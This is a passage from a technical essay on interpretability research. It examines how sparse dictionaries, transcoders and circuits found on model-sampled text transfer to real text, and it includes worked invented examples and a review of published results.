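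The dictionaries fail on scientific papers. Their error on reference lists is almost twice as large, the relevant latents are missing, and probes confirm that the model represents something the dictionaries don't capture. This failure would have been hard to predict from the overall FVU of 0.25. Code also needs more work, since configuration files failed the probe.

A monitor for a rare behaviour would need its own test, even on web pages, because none of the 20 concepts was a rare behaviour and the sampled-text dictionary lacked 70% of the rarest latents. Before relying on a monitor, the researcher would have to collect labelled examples of the behaviour, find a latent that detects them with few false alarms, and check that latent's effect on the model's output.

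## Testing transcoders and circuits on real text

A circuit depends on the prompts used to find it and, if it is made of transcoder latents, also on the corpus used to fit the transcoders. Suppose a researcher traces how a chat model answers one question, using the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, which the developers tuned on rollouts. On a web page, the transcoders might describe the model's layers badly, and the researcher would need to fit them again. The transcoders might also describe the layers well while the model reaches the same answer by another route, and then the researcher would need to trace the circuit on new prompts.

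Researchers can avoid depending on a fitted dictionary by building circuits from the model's own parts, such as its MLP neurons and its attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Most experiments on whether circuits generalise use such parts.

### Connections in the weights

A transcoder latent's direct contribution to a later latent is its activation, which depends on the prompt, times a dot product that depends only on the transcoders' weights. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2 and an activation of 0 contributes nothing.

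Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the weights alone can reveal a lot about a latent. If $W_E$ is the matrix of the model's token embeddings, the entries of

$$W_E^\top f_{\text{enc}}$$

give the direct effect of every token in the vocabulary on a latent with encoder direction $f_{\text{enc}}$. For one early latent in GPT-2, the highest entries belonged to surname endings such as "kowski" and "chenko". In a blind case study, they investigated a later latent without reading any text that activated it. They traced its inputs back to latents for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, and guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations. The text confirmed this. (The study wasn't entirely free of text, because they traced the connections on prompts where the latent was highly active.)

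These connections still depend on the text used to fit the transcoder. If that text contained few citations, the transcoder may have no latent for them, and analyzing its weights would not reveal the missing connection. If one transcoder has a single latent for years and another has a separate latent for each decade, a connection represented by one number in the first is spread over many numbers in the second.

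Large dot products can also be meaningless. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games, and many had no clear relation to games. They attribute this to interference: with millions of latents in one activation space, two that are never active together can still have a large dot product. To filter out such pairs, they multiplied each connection $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how active latent $i$ is when latent $j$ is active:

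$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

This made many more of the top connections interpretable, but the averages depend on the corpus used to compute them. Suppose $V_{ij}$ is 0.8 and the fraction is 2.5 on sampled text, so the connection scores 2.0. If the two latents never occur together on real text, the connection scores 0 there, even though the transcoder and weights are the same. A ranking meant to describe the model on real text should therefore use averages from real text. That ranking will still miss connections through which one latent keeps another inactive, because the two will rarely be active together.

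### Attribution graphs and error nodes

An attribution graph describes how a model produced one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues built theirs with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP in an 18-layer model with the largest of these transcoders left the most likely next token unchanged in about 50% of test cases. (The test covered only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.)

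To describe the original model more closely, researchers add back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it. They also freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original model's run on a given prompt. The result reproduces the model's output exactly, but only on that prompt, because the added errors are specific to it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. The match is therefore not evidence that the transcoders are good.

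The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the candidate outputs. An edge's weight is the activation of its source times the strength of the connection between the two nodes. Given the name of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N, the 18-layer model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph contained paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote each word's first letter, and from there to latents that promote "DAG". Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoders don't explain how the errors arose.

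To measure how much of an output depends on errors, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's inputs to sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the influence of each node on every other node along paths of all lengths. Every path traced back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node. The tokens' share of the influence is called the replacement score, and the remainder can be called the error share.

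Suppose that an output gets 60% of its input from latent P, 30% from latent Q and 10% from an error node. P gets 20% of its input from errors and Q gets 50%, with the rest coming from tokens. The error share is

$$0.10 + 0.60 \times 0.20 + 0.30 \times 0.50 = 0.37.$$

If the same transcoders run on real text that contains something they have no latent for, the reconstruction misses part of an MLP's output, and that part reaches later latents through an error node. If P now gets 60% of its input from errors, the error share rises to 0.61. Unlike FVU, the error share largely excludes errors in directions that don't affect the output in question.

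Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not determine what had activated the latents related to refusal. They suggest that the prompt was too unlike typical prompts for the transcoder to reconstruct well.

An error share needs a baseline because it also depends on the transcoder's design. On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents had a replacement score of 0.61, while per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents scored 0.37. Pruning also affects the share, because pruned nodes count as errors. The fairest comparison uses unpruned graphs for the same prompts, made with transcoders of the same design fitted on real text.

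A low error share doesn't guarantee that the graph is right. The graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't show why the model attended to a particular token. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the answer to a multiple-choice question, the graph led back to the letter of the correct option but didn't show how the model had identified that option as correct. They also note that a transcoder with no error on its training text could still compute a different function from the model's and fail on other text.

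The graph's predictions therefore need to be tested by intervening on the model. Across pairs of latents, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier latent from the model. The predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers downstream. Researchers can run such tests on open models with *circuit-tracer*, a software library that also computes the graphs and their error nodes.

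Some graphs already describe text that a model wrote. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces the word "Wait" at a point where the model stops to reconsider in a sampled solution to a math problem. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* compares the graphs of correct and incorrect reasoning steps and finds that the structural signs of an error are highly specific to the type of task. Patterns found on one kind of rollout may therefore not carry over even to another kind.

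Graphs made of neurons don't need a fitting corpus. Ameisen and colleagues found them clearly worse than graphs made of latents, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a less clear difference on 30 prompts. With 10 to 100 active units, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than sparsely active neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. If neurons work well enough for a given model, they provide a useful check on transcoders fitted on sampled text.

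### When the prompts change

The best-studied circuit in a language model predicts the last word of sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If John and Mary go shopping and John then hands over a drink, for example, the correct last word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained this behaviour in GPT-2 Small with 26 attention heads. In outline, the circuit finds the names, suppresses any that occur twice and outputs the remaining one.

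That procedure should fail if Mary is also mentioned twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by adding "Mary was happy" to the prompt, and then another sentence about Mary. For both the model and the circuit, they measured the log probability of "Mary" minus that of "John". Faithfulness is the circuit's difference divided by the model's, so the ideal value is 1.

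| Mentions of Mary | Model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model, so it no longer described the model. This happened because researchers test a circuit on its own by replacing everything outside it with average activations. The original circuit had no path from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repeated names, so those heads received information only about the repeated "John". When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer prompts, they found the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus 10 connections for one additional mention and 20 for two. These circuits had a faithfulness of 0.77 and 0.78. The original circuit was incomplete rather than wrong, but a researcher who looked only for a drop in performance would have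 missed the problem.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found more generally that seemingly minor changes in how researchers remove the rest of the model can greatly affect faithfulness. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a related weakness in simplified models. They trained small models on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified their internal representations. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on data that required generalisation than on familiar data. They sometimes generalised worse than the originals and sometimes better, as the circuit for names did.

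Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits found on one version of a task were also faithful on another. Using three models, they compared 136 pairs of task versions that differed in wording, complexity or subject. In 43 pairs, both circuits were faithful on the other version, in 86 only one was, and in 7 neither was. One task listed objects in boxes and asked what was in a particular box. For Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

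Most pairs transferred in one direction only, so circuits found on sampled prompts have to be tested on natural text. Finding one circuit on a mix of the two kinds of prompt would hide a failure to transfer. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic with the box task, they got a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuits found on each task alone failed on the other.

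### Edge overlap and its baseline

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, the median index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer. These values are too close for overlap to predict transfer.

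Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a reason for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They had five Pythia models copy sequences of tokens and varied only how common the tokens were in the Pile, the models' training corpus. This resembles one effect of switching to sampled text, which changes how often tokens occur. Circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different connections. Yet the connections specific to one frequency range also worked on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small models trained to use two separate mechanisms, so the tests weren't simply insensitive.

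*Certified Circuits* (2026), which works with images, argues that a circuit can't be expected to transfer if it changes when someone edits its dataset. Makou and colleagues' result weakens this argument, because their circuits changed even between repeated runs on the same kind of data and still transferred. The result also complicates a conclusion that Wu, Tonin and Cevher draw in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). On a grammar task in GPT-2 Small, they found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no connections, and concluded that the model uses different circuits for different templates. That may be true, and the failures Rai and colleagues observed suggest it sometimes is, but low overlap can't establish it without a transfer test.

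Overlap is still useful for locating differences, provided there is a baseline. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the same prompts with replacement and searched for a circuit each time. The average overlap was 0.56. It was 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts instead, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because they did not paraphrase one of the three tasks. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. The search settings also have to stay the same, since changing them in one case reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.09.

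*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a fuller set of controls. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, rewording the instruction gave a circuit that shared 75% of its connections with the original circuit. Circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65–70%, so the rewording made no detectable difference. Circuits for related tasks shared 24–49%, and random circuits shared less than 5%.

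Another task's circuit is also a good control when testing faithfulness. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), when circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLPs, removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as removing the task's own circuit. So a large drop in accuracy on real text may show only that the circuit contains parts the model needs for almost everything. Circuits made of neurons were more specific to their tasks but less consistent within each task.

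### Circuits on natural text

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) come closest to the test needed for sampled text. They studied how Pythia-1B chooses "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Using sentences built from templates, they reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head.

Let $G$ be the average log ratio between the probabilities of the correct and the incorrect verb. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages changes this to $G_{\text{avg}}$. Replacing them with activations from the sentence with the other subject changes it to $G_{\text{swap}}$. If $G_{\text{other}}$ is the value when the model simply reads that other sentence, then

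$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}.$$

On the templates, $G$ was 3.48, $G_{\text{avg}}$ was 0.76, $G_{\text{swap}}$ was −2.29 and $G_{\text{other}}$ was −3.48, so necessity was 78% and sufficiency was 83%. On 80 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, necessity was 73% and sufficiency was 82%.

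So a circuit found on artificial sentences can work well on natural ones. The passages weren't entirely natural, because each needed a counterpart with the other subject, and Yao and colleagues wrote these by hand. The circuit also depended on wording, since it failed on templates with an added adverb. Researchers, rather than the model, wrote the templates.

Two other studies had similar results. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found a circuit on a specially built dataset, then removed it while the model answered questions from standard collections such as Natural Questions and HotPotQA. This reduced accuracy more than removing a random circuit did. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) applied circuits for relations between sentences, such as cause and reason, to other annotated corpora and compared them with circuits found on those corpora. The transferred circuits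 did about as well when they had about 200 connections, but with 100 they reached only 50% faithfulness on the most difficult corpus.

Research on vision gives a reason not to take such results for granted. Researchers often study a unit in an image network by generating an image that activates it as strongly as possible. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) reports that these images take different paths through the network from natural images. I expect a smaller difference between sampled and real text, because sampled text comes from the distribution the model learned rather than from a search for extreme activations. But strong activation on sampled text doesn't by itself show that real text follows the same path.

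### A transfer test for one circuit

A full test would find one circuit on sampled prompts and another on natural passages where the model shows the same behaviour, then compare their faithfulness, their connections and the error shares of their graphs. No published study appears to have done all of this.

The invented case from the dictionary test, again with made-up numbers, can show how this would work. The researcher wants to know how the base model makes verbs agree with their subjects. They search both the sampled corpus and real text for sentences in which a phrase separates the subject from "is" or "are", and cut each sentence off before the verb. For each one, they write a counterpart by switching the subject between singular and plural.

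They keep only the pairs on which the model prefers the correct verb in both versions, and record how many they discard from each corpus. If the model fails much more often on real text, its behaviour has changed, and a circuit for the successful cases explains only part of that behaviour. They set aside 200 pairs from each corpus for testing and search for circuits on 400 others.

They start with heads and neurons, so that only the prompts differ.

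| Circuit found on | Tested on | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled prompts | Sampled prompts | 80% | 84% |
| Natural passages | Sampled prompts | 78% | 82% |
| Sampled prompts | Natural passages | 62% | 68% |
| Natural passages | Natural passages | 77% | 81% |

On natural passages, the circuit found on sampled prompts is 13 points less sufficient than the one found on natural text. The researcher resamples the test passages to check that the difference isn't due to a few of them. Most of the difference comes from the 75 passages, out of 200, in which more than four tokens separate the subject from the verb. On those, the sampled-prompt circuit is 48% sufficient and the natural-text circuit 79%, compared with 80% and 82% on the other 125. Few of the sampled prompts had more than four tokens between the subject and the verb.

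Comparing the circuits' connections helps to explain the difference. Two circuits found on separate halves of the sampled prompts overlap by 0.66, and two found on halves of the natural passages overlap by 0.62. Between the two corpora, with equally large sets of prompts, the overlap is 0.54, so most of the mismatch would occur even if both circuits came from the same corpus. But one attention head appears in nearly every circuit found on natural passages and in almost none found on sampled prompts. Adding it to the sampled-prompt circuit raises sufficiency on the longer passages from 48% to 74%. As with the repeated names in GPT-2, the circuit was missing a part that the model hardly used on the original prompts.

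Next, the researcher builds attribution graphs for both sets of prompts, using some transcoders fitted on sampled text and others fitted on real text. The table gives average error shares.

| Transcoders fitted on | Sampled prompts | Natural passages |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Real text | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Both do slightly worse on natural passages, so the relevant comparison is within the right-hand column, where fitting on sampled text adds 0.07. Most of the increase comes from sentences with a citation between the subject and the verb. The sampled-text dictionaries had no good latents for reference lists, and the transcoders appear to lack them too.

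Within one set of transcoders, the researcher can directly check whether the same latents encode the subject's number (singular or plural) on both kinds of text. Comparing latents between the two sets is harder because the researcher must first match them, and a latent may lack a match only because the random seeds differed. To confirm that the latents do what the graphs suggest, the researcher swaps their activations between the singular and plural versions of each sentence. This reverses the model's choice of verb in 88% of cases on sampled prompts. On natural passages, it does so in 84% of cases without a citation but only 55% of cases with one.

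The circuit's failure on long sentences is due to the prompts, since it appeared before any transcoder was involved. The failure on citations is at least partly due to the transcoders, because those fitted on real text have a lower error share on the same passages. More varied prompts would address the failure on long sentences but would not add the latents that the transcoders are missing.

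## What to do when a dictionary fails on real text

In the invented case, the dictionary fitted on sampled text failed on reference lists because it had no latents for them. The latent labeled "apologies" worked on web pages, but its label was wrong there. A researcher can easily fix a wrong label by writing a new one from real text, without changing the dictionary. Missing latents require some kind of new fit, and the options differ in how much text and computation they need.

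| Remedy | Main cost | What it can fix | What it may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | A sample of real text | Wrong explanations | Missing latents |
| Mixing in real text | A new fit and a lot of real text | Broad gaps in coverage | Features that are rare in real text too |
| Oversampling a domain | A new fit and some text from the domain | Missing features in that domain | Gaps that nobody noticed |
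| Widening the dictionary | A larger fit, usually on more text | Features that are rare in the corpus | Features absent from the corpus |
| Fine-tuning | A short run on the new activations | Poor reconstruction | Missing latents |
| A second dictionary | A small fit on the domain | Features the first dictionary missed | Flaws in the first dictionary's latents |

### Changing the mix of text

If a share $r$ of the corpus is real and the rest is sampled, a feature's frequency in the mixture is

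$$f_{\text{mix}} = r\,f_{\text{real}} + (1-r)\,f_{\text{sampled}}.$$

The earlier feature occurs once per million tokens of real text and a tenth as often in the model's own text. It would occur 0.19 times per million tokens in a corpus with 10% real text, and 0.55 times with 50%. By the rough threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with a million alive latents has even odds of containing a latent for a feature that occurs about once per million tokens, so this feature is too rare for even odds in either corpus. Mixing helps much more with features that are common in real text but almost absent from the model's own text. If such a feature occurs 1,000 times per million tokens of real text, it occurs about 100 times per million in a corpus that is 10% real.

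Oversampling can make such a feature more common than it is in real text, which mixing can never do. Suppose a domain makes up 1% of the corpus and the researcher raises its share to 10%. Features found only in that domain become ten times as common, while features found only outside it become about 9% rarer. By the same threshold, this helps the domain's features as much as making the dictionary ten times as wide would.

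A small amount of text may be enough when a feature is concentrated in one kind of document. Suppose author names make up 10% of the tokens in reference lists. For a dictionary with 16,384 alive latents, the threshold is about 60 occurrences per million tokens, or 6,000 in a corpus of 100 million. Reference lists totaling 60,000 tokens would contain that many. A million tokens, or 1% of the corpus, would be safer, because the threshold is only a rough guide and finer distinctions need more examples.

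Anthropic has also tried adding text from a domain of interest to a standard pretraining corpus. The researcher has to know which domain to add, so this can't fix a gap that no test has revealed. Oversampling a domain may produce narrow latents that absorb part of a more general one, so the repaired dictionary needs testing both on that domain and on real text in its usual proportions.

A researcher can widen the dictionary without naming a domain, but this takes much more computation and doesn't help with a feature that never occurs in the corpus. A feature that has become ten times rarer needs a dictionary about ten times as wide. If the corpus also has too few examples of the feature, the researcher may need ten times as much text. The computation for fitting grows roughly with the number of latents times the number of tokens, so both changes together would take about a hundred times as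 much.

### Data for chat models

A more varied corpus can create new problems. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes choosing data for an SAE on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which it needed for a chat interface where users could strengthen or suppress individual latents. SAEs fitted on web text such as FineWeb had interesting latents but didn't transfer as well to chat. Mixtures of chat, instructions and web text gave a wider range of latents, but far more of them were dead or very rarely active. Many latents from the mixtures were interpretable but seemed much less suitable for changing the model's behaviour. Goodfire settled on the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

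Goodfire suspects that the mixtures spread the same number of tokens over more features, leaving each latent undertrained. If so, adding real text to a sampled corpus should work better when the total number of tokens also increases. Goodfire published no figures for this comparison and didn't test mixtures of sampled and real text, so the result is a reason to watch for dead latents, not to avoid mixing.

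Goodfire also suspected that web text fails because many influential latents are active on the chat template's special tokens. *Breaking the Block* has results that fit this explanation. Its method, FAST, fits an SAE on complete dialogues and processes each one separately. The paper compared FAST with two SAEs fitted on blocks of joined text, one from the Pile and the other from the same pool of dialogues as FAST. The table shows squared error on special tokens for one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper reports these errors as base-2 logarithms, which make the differences look smaller.

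| Text used for fitting | Base-2 logarithm of error | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, joined into blocks | 5.20 | 37 |
| Dialogues, joined into blocks | 1.51 | 2.8 |
| Dialogues, kept separate (FAST) | 0.65 | 1.6 |

Switching from the Pile to dialogues accounts for the 13-fold difference mentioned earlier, and keeping the dialogues separate removes almost half of the remaining error. The differences are much smaller across all tokens together. For one layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the error was 0.62 with the Pile, 0.53 with dialogues, and 0.52 with the dialogues kept separate.

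For interpretability, however, keeping the dialogues separate mattered more than switching to them from the Pile. GPT-4o rated each latent on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using the five passages that activated it most strongly. It gave one of the top two ratings to 7.0% of latents from the Pile SAE, 10.2% from the SAE fitted on joined dialogues and 21.1% from FAST, which keeps dialogues separate. Top passages are weak evidence of meaning, as the BERT experiments showed, but the test was the same for all three SAEs.

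When a chat dictionary fails on the template, one remedy is to train with FAST. The FAST SAE took less time to train than the other two SAEs on the same number of tokens. FAST needs no new rollouts because it can use existing collections of dialogues.

### Fine-tuning or a second dictionary

An experiment on Gemma 2B compared three ways to cover a specialised subject when a general SAE already exists. The general SAE was trained on web text. Each subject, such as high-school biology or college mathematics, had a collection of textbooks with 1 to 10 million tokens. The first method fine-tuned the general SAE on the textbooks. The second fitted a new SAE, an eighth as wide, on the textbooks alone. The third fitted an SAE of the same size as the second to whatever the general SAE had failed to reconstruct.

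If $\hat{x}$ is the general SAE's reconstruction, the third method minimises

$$\|(x - \hat{x}) - \hat{r}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the second dictionary's output and $z$ contains its latents' activations. The final reconstruction is $\hat{x} + \hat{r}$. The simplified case from earlier, with perpendicular features of fixed strength, explains why this should favour features that the first dictionary lacks. A latent for a feature of strength $a_i$ has activation $a_i - \lambda/2$, so it leaves $\lambda/2$ of the feature unexplained. With the same $\lambda$, a second latent for that remainder would lower the loss by nothing. A feature that the first dictionary missed entirely still has its full strength $a_i$, so a latent for it is worth as much as ever.

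The second dictionary recovered slightly less of the loss that the general SAE had added on the textbooks than fine-tuning or the new SAE did. But its latents activated less often on ordinary web text and were less similar to the general SAE's latents. Two people rated how specific latents were to the subject, without knowing which SAE each came from. They rated the second dictionary's latents as more specific than the new SAE's in both mathematics and biology. They marked 22 of the second dictionary's 200 latents as particularly good, against 7 from the new SAE.

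Fine-tuning hardly changed the encoder directions. The latents were active on almost the same text as before and had the same interpretations, so the better reconstruction came from small adjustments to many latents. For the invented researcher, fine-tuning on scientific papers might halve the error on reference lists without producing a latent for author names, and a probe limited to one latent would still fail.

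These results come from one layer of one model, and a longer fine-tuning run on more text might still form new latents. They suggest using fine-tuning to get a faithful summary of the activations and a second dictionary to find what the first one missed. A second dictionary also leaves the original latents and their labels unchanged, but the researcher then has two sets of latents to interpret, and the combined L0 is the sum of the two dictionaries' L0s.

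### When the model has changed

Fine-tuning the dictionary makes more sense when it has the right latents but the model's activations have shifted. For Mistral 7B, fine-tuning the base model's SAE on 5 million tokens brought it close to the chat model's own SAE. The most detailed study of this kind of repair is by Gupte and colleagues, who trained models on text those models had generated.

Gupte and colleagues trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B on each model's own output for five generations. Each generation used about 5 million tokens, which the current model sampled at temperature 1 without truncation. A control started from the same model and trained on an equal amount of fresh text from the Pile. They applied the original SAE to every generation, both frozen and fine-tuned on that generation's activations.

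This experiment changes the model as well as the text, so it shows what happens when a dictionary goes out of date. It doesn't test how a dictionary fitted on sampled text would describe an unchanged model. The reconstruction tests used OpenWebText in every generation.

The control matters because any further training can change a model. The Pythia control trained only on real text, but its perplexity on held-out real text still rose from 23.2 to about 30. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher value means worse predictions. After five generations, the Pythia model trained on its own text had 2.13 times the control's perplexity. For Gemma, the ratio was 1.46.

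### The cost of an outdated dictionary

Gupte and colleagues use a linear autoencoder to tell apart two reasons reconstruction might get worse. The dictionary may be out of date, or the new activations may be harder for any dictionary of that size to reconstruct.

Let $h$ be an activation with its average subtracted, and let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$ be the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. The autoencoder keeps $k$ perpendicular directions and discards the rest, so its reconstruction is $Ph$, where $P$ is the projection onto those directions. Its average error is

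$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - Ph\|_2^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) - \mathrm{tr}(P\Sigma).$$

The first term is the total variance, and the second is the variance along the directions that the autoencoder keeps. The error is therefore lowest when $P$ keeps the $k$ directions with the most variance.

After $t$ generations, the covariance is $\Sigma_t$ and the best projection is $P_t$. A frozen autoencoder still uses the original projection $P_0$. Subtracting the lowest possible error from the frozen autoencoder's error gives the cost of being out of date:

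$$S_t = \mathrm{tr}\big[(P_t - P_0)\,\Sigma_t\big] \ge 0.$$

For a two-dimensional example, suppose that the activations have variance 9 in one direction and 1 in the perpendicular direction, and that the autoencoder keeps only one direction. The lowest error is 1. If further training turns the main direction by an angle $\theta$ without changing the variances, the cost of the old dictionary is

$$S_t = (9 - 1)\sin^2\theta.$$

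At 30 degrees this is 2, so the frozen autoencoder's error rises from 1 to 3, and refitting brings it back to 1.

Now suppose that training doesn't change the directions but adds 3 to both variances. The error rises from 1 to 4, but the old direction is still the best one, so $S_t$ is zero and refitting would not reduce the error.

The control makes it possible to isolate the part of this cost that comes from training on the model's own text. Let $D_{\text{frozen}}$ be the error on that model minus the error on the control, both with the frozen autoencoder, and let $D_{\text{refit}}$ be the same difference after refitting. Then

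$$D_{\text{frozen}} - D_{\text{refit}} = S_{\text{own text}} - S_{\text{control}}.$$

The part of the gap that refitting closes exactly equals the extra error from using the outdated dictionary. A real SAE is not linear, and fine-tuning may not find its best weights, so the equation is only a guide to the experiments.

### What fine-tuning restored

In most of the experiments, as in the first example, the dictionary was out of date but refitting it helped. The table compares each model with its control.

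| Model and layer | Reconstruction, frozen SAE | Reconstruction, fine-tuned SAE | Sparse probes, fine-tuned SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Steadily worse | Mostly recovered | Still worse |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | Largely stable | Almost no gap | Largely stable |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Moderately worse | Almost no gap | Mostly recovered |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Much worse | Almost no gap | No consistent trend |

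On Pythia, the frozen SAEs got worse at all three widths, from 4,096 to 65,536 latents, and for all three SAE types. The widest did worst, so widening a dictionary may make it more vulnerable to later changes in the model. Fine-tuning the SAEs removed most of the gap in explained variance and squared error, but less of the gap in L0, especially for JumpReLU SAEs.

On Gemma, the damage to the frozen SAEs increased with depth. Gupte and colleagues suggest that early layers represent properties of individual tokens, which change little, while later layers represent more abstract properties, but they didn't test this explanation. A researcher who checks only an early layer after a model update could still miss a serious failure in a later one.

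The probes on Pythia are the main reason to check more than reconstruction. They covered 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession or the language of a text. After fine-tuning, only the probes limited to a few latents still performed worse than on the control, and the gap was largest for probes with a single latent.

By the rotation argument from the discussion of *FaithfulSAE*, information in a linear autoencoder can spread over more units without any change in the reconstructions. For example, suppose that unit $z_1$ is 1 when a text is about law and −1 otherwise, while $z_2$ is 2 or −2 at random. A probe on $z_1$ alone is always right. Rotating the two units by 45 degrees gives

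$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Now $z_1'$ is $3/\sqrt{2}$ or $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for legal texts and $1/\sqrt{2}$ or $-3/\sqrt{2}$ for the others. If legal and other texts are equally common, no single threshold on $z_1'$ classifies more than 75% of texts correctly, and the same holds for $z_2'$. A probe that uses both can calculate $(z_1' - z_2')/\sqrt{2} = z_1$ and again classify every text correctly.

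Fine-tuning does not necessarily spread information this way, and Gemma showed no lasting loss. The difference between the two models is hard to interpret because Gupte and colleagues trained each model only once per condition. They also trained Gemma at lower numerical precision, which may have made its updates smaller.

After any repair, the researcher should repeat the latent-level tests (matching, sparse probes and rescoring the old explanations) on text that wasn't used for the repair. A dictionary fitted from scratch needs entirely new labels. If the researcher oversampled reference lists, the tests should also cover other concepts, since the dictionary may now have fewer latents for them.

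Someone who fine-tunes a sampled-text dictionary to repair it should give a real-text dictionary the same additional training and compare the two. Otherwise, a change that any additional training would cause could be mistaken for an effect of the repair.

### Neurons instead of a dictionary

Another option is to use units the model already has, such as MLP neurons. Each neuron has an activation on every token and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the model's internal state. Neurons don't have to be fitted separately, so they don't depend on a second training corpus or random seed, and none can be missing because a feature was rare in some sample. Researchers turned to dictionaries largely because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several studies from late 2026 question how common this is.

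In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples of such neurons. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. The estimates come from preliminary audits and depend on how many weak activations one counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on stories about other voyages.

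In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported related results from Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's internal state. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is narrower than claiming that 99% of neurons have a single meaning, since a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions.

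Neurons have disadvantages too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that learned latents score as more interpretable on standard evaluations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, but the number of neurons can still be large. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

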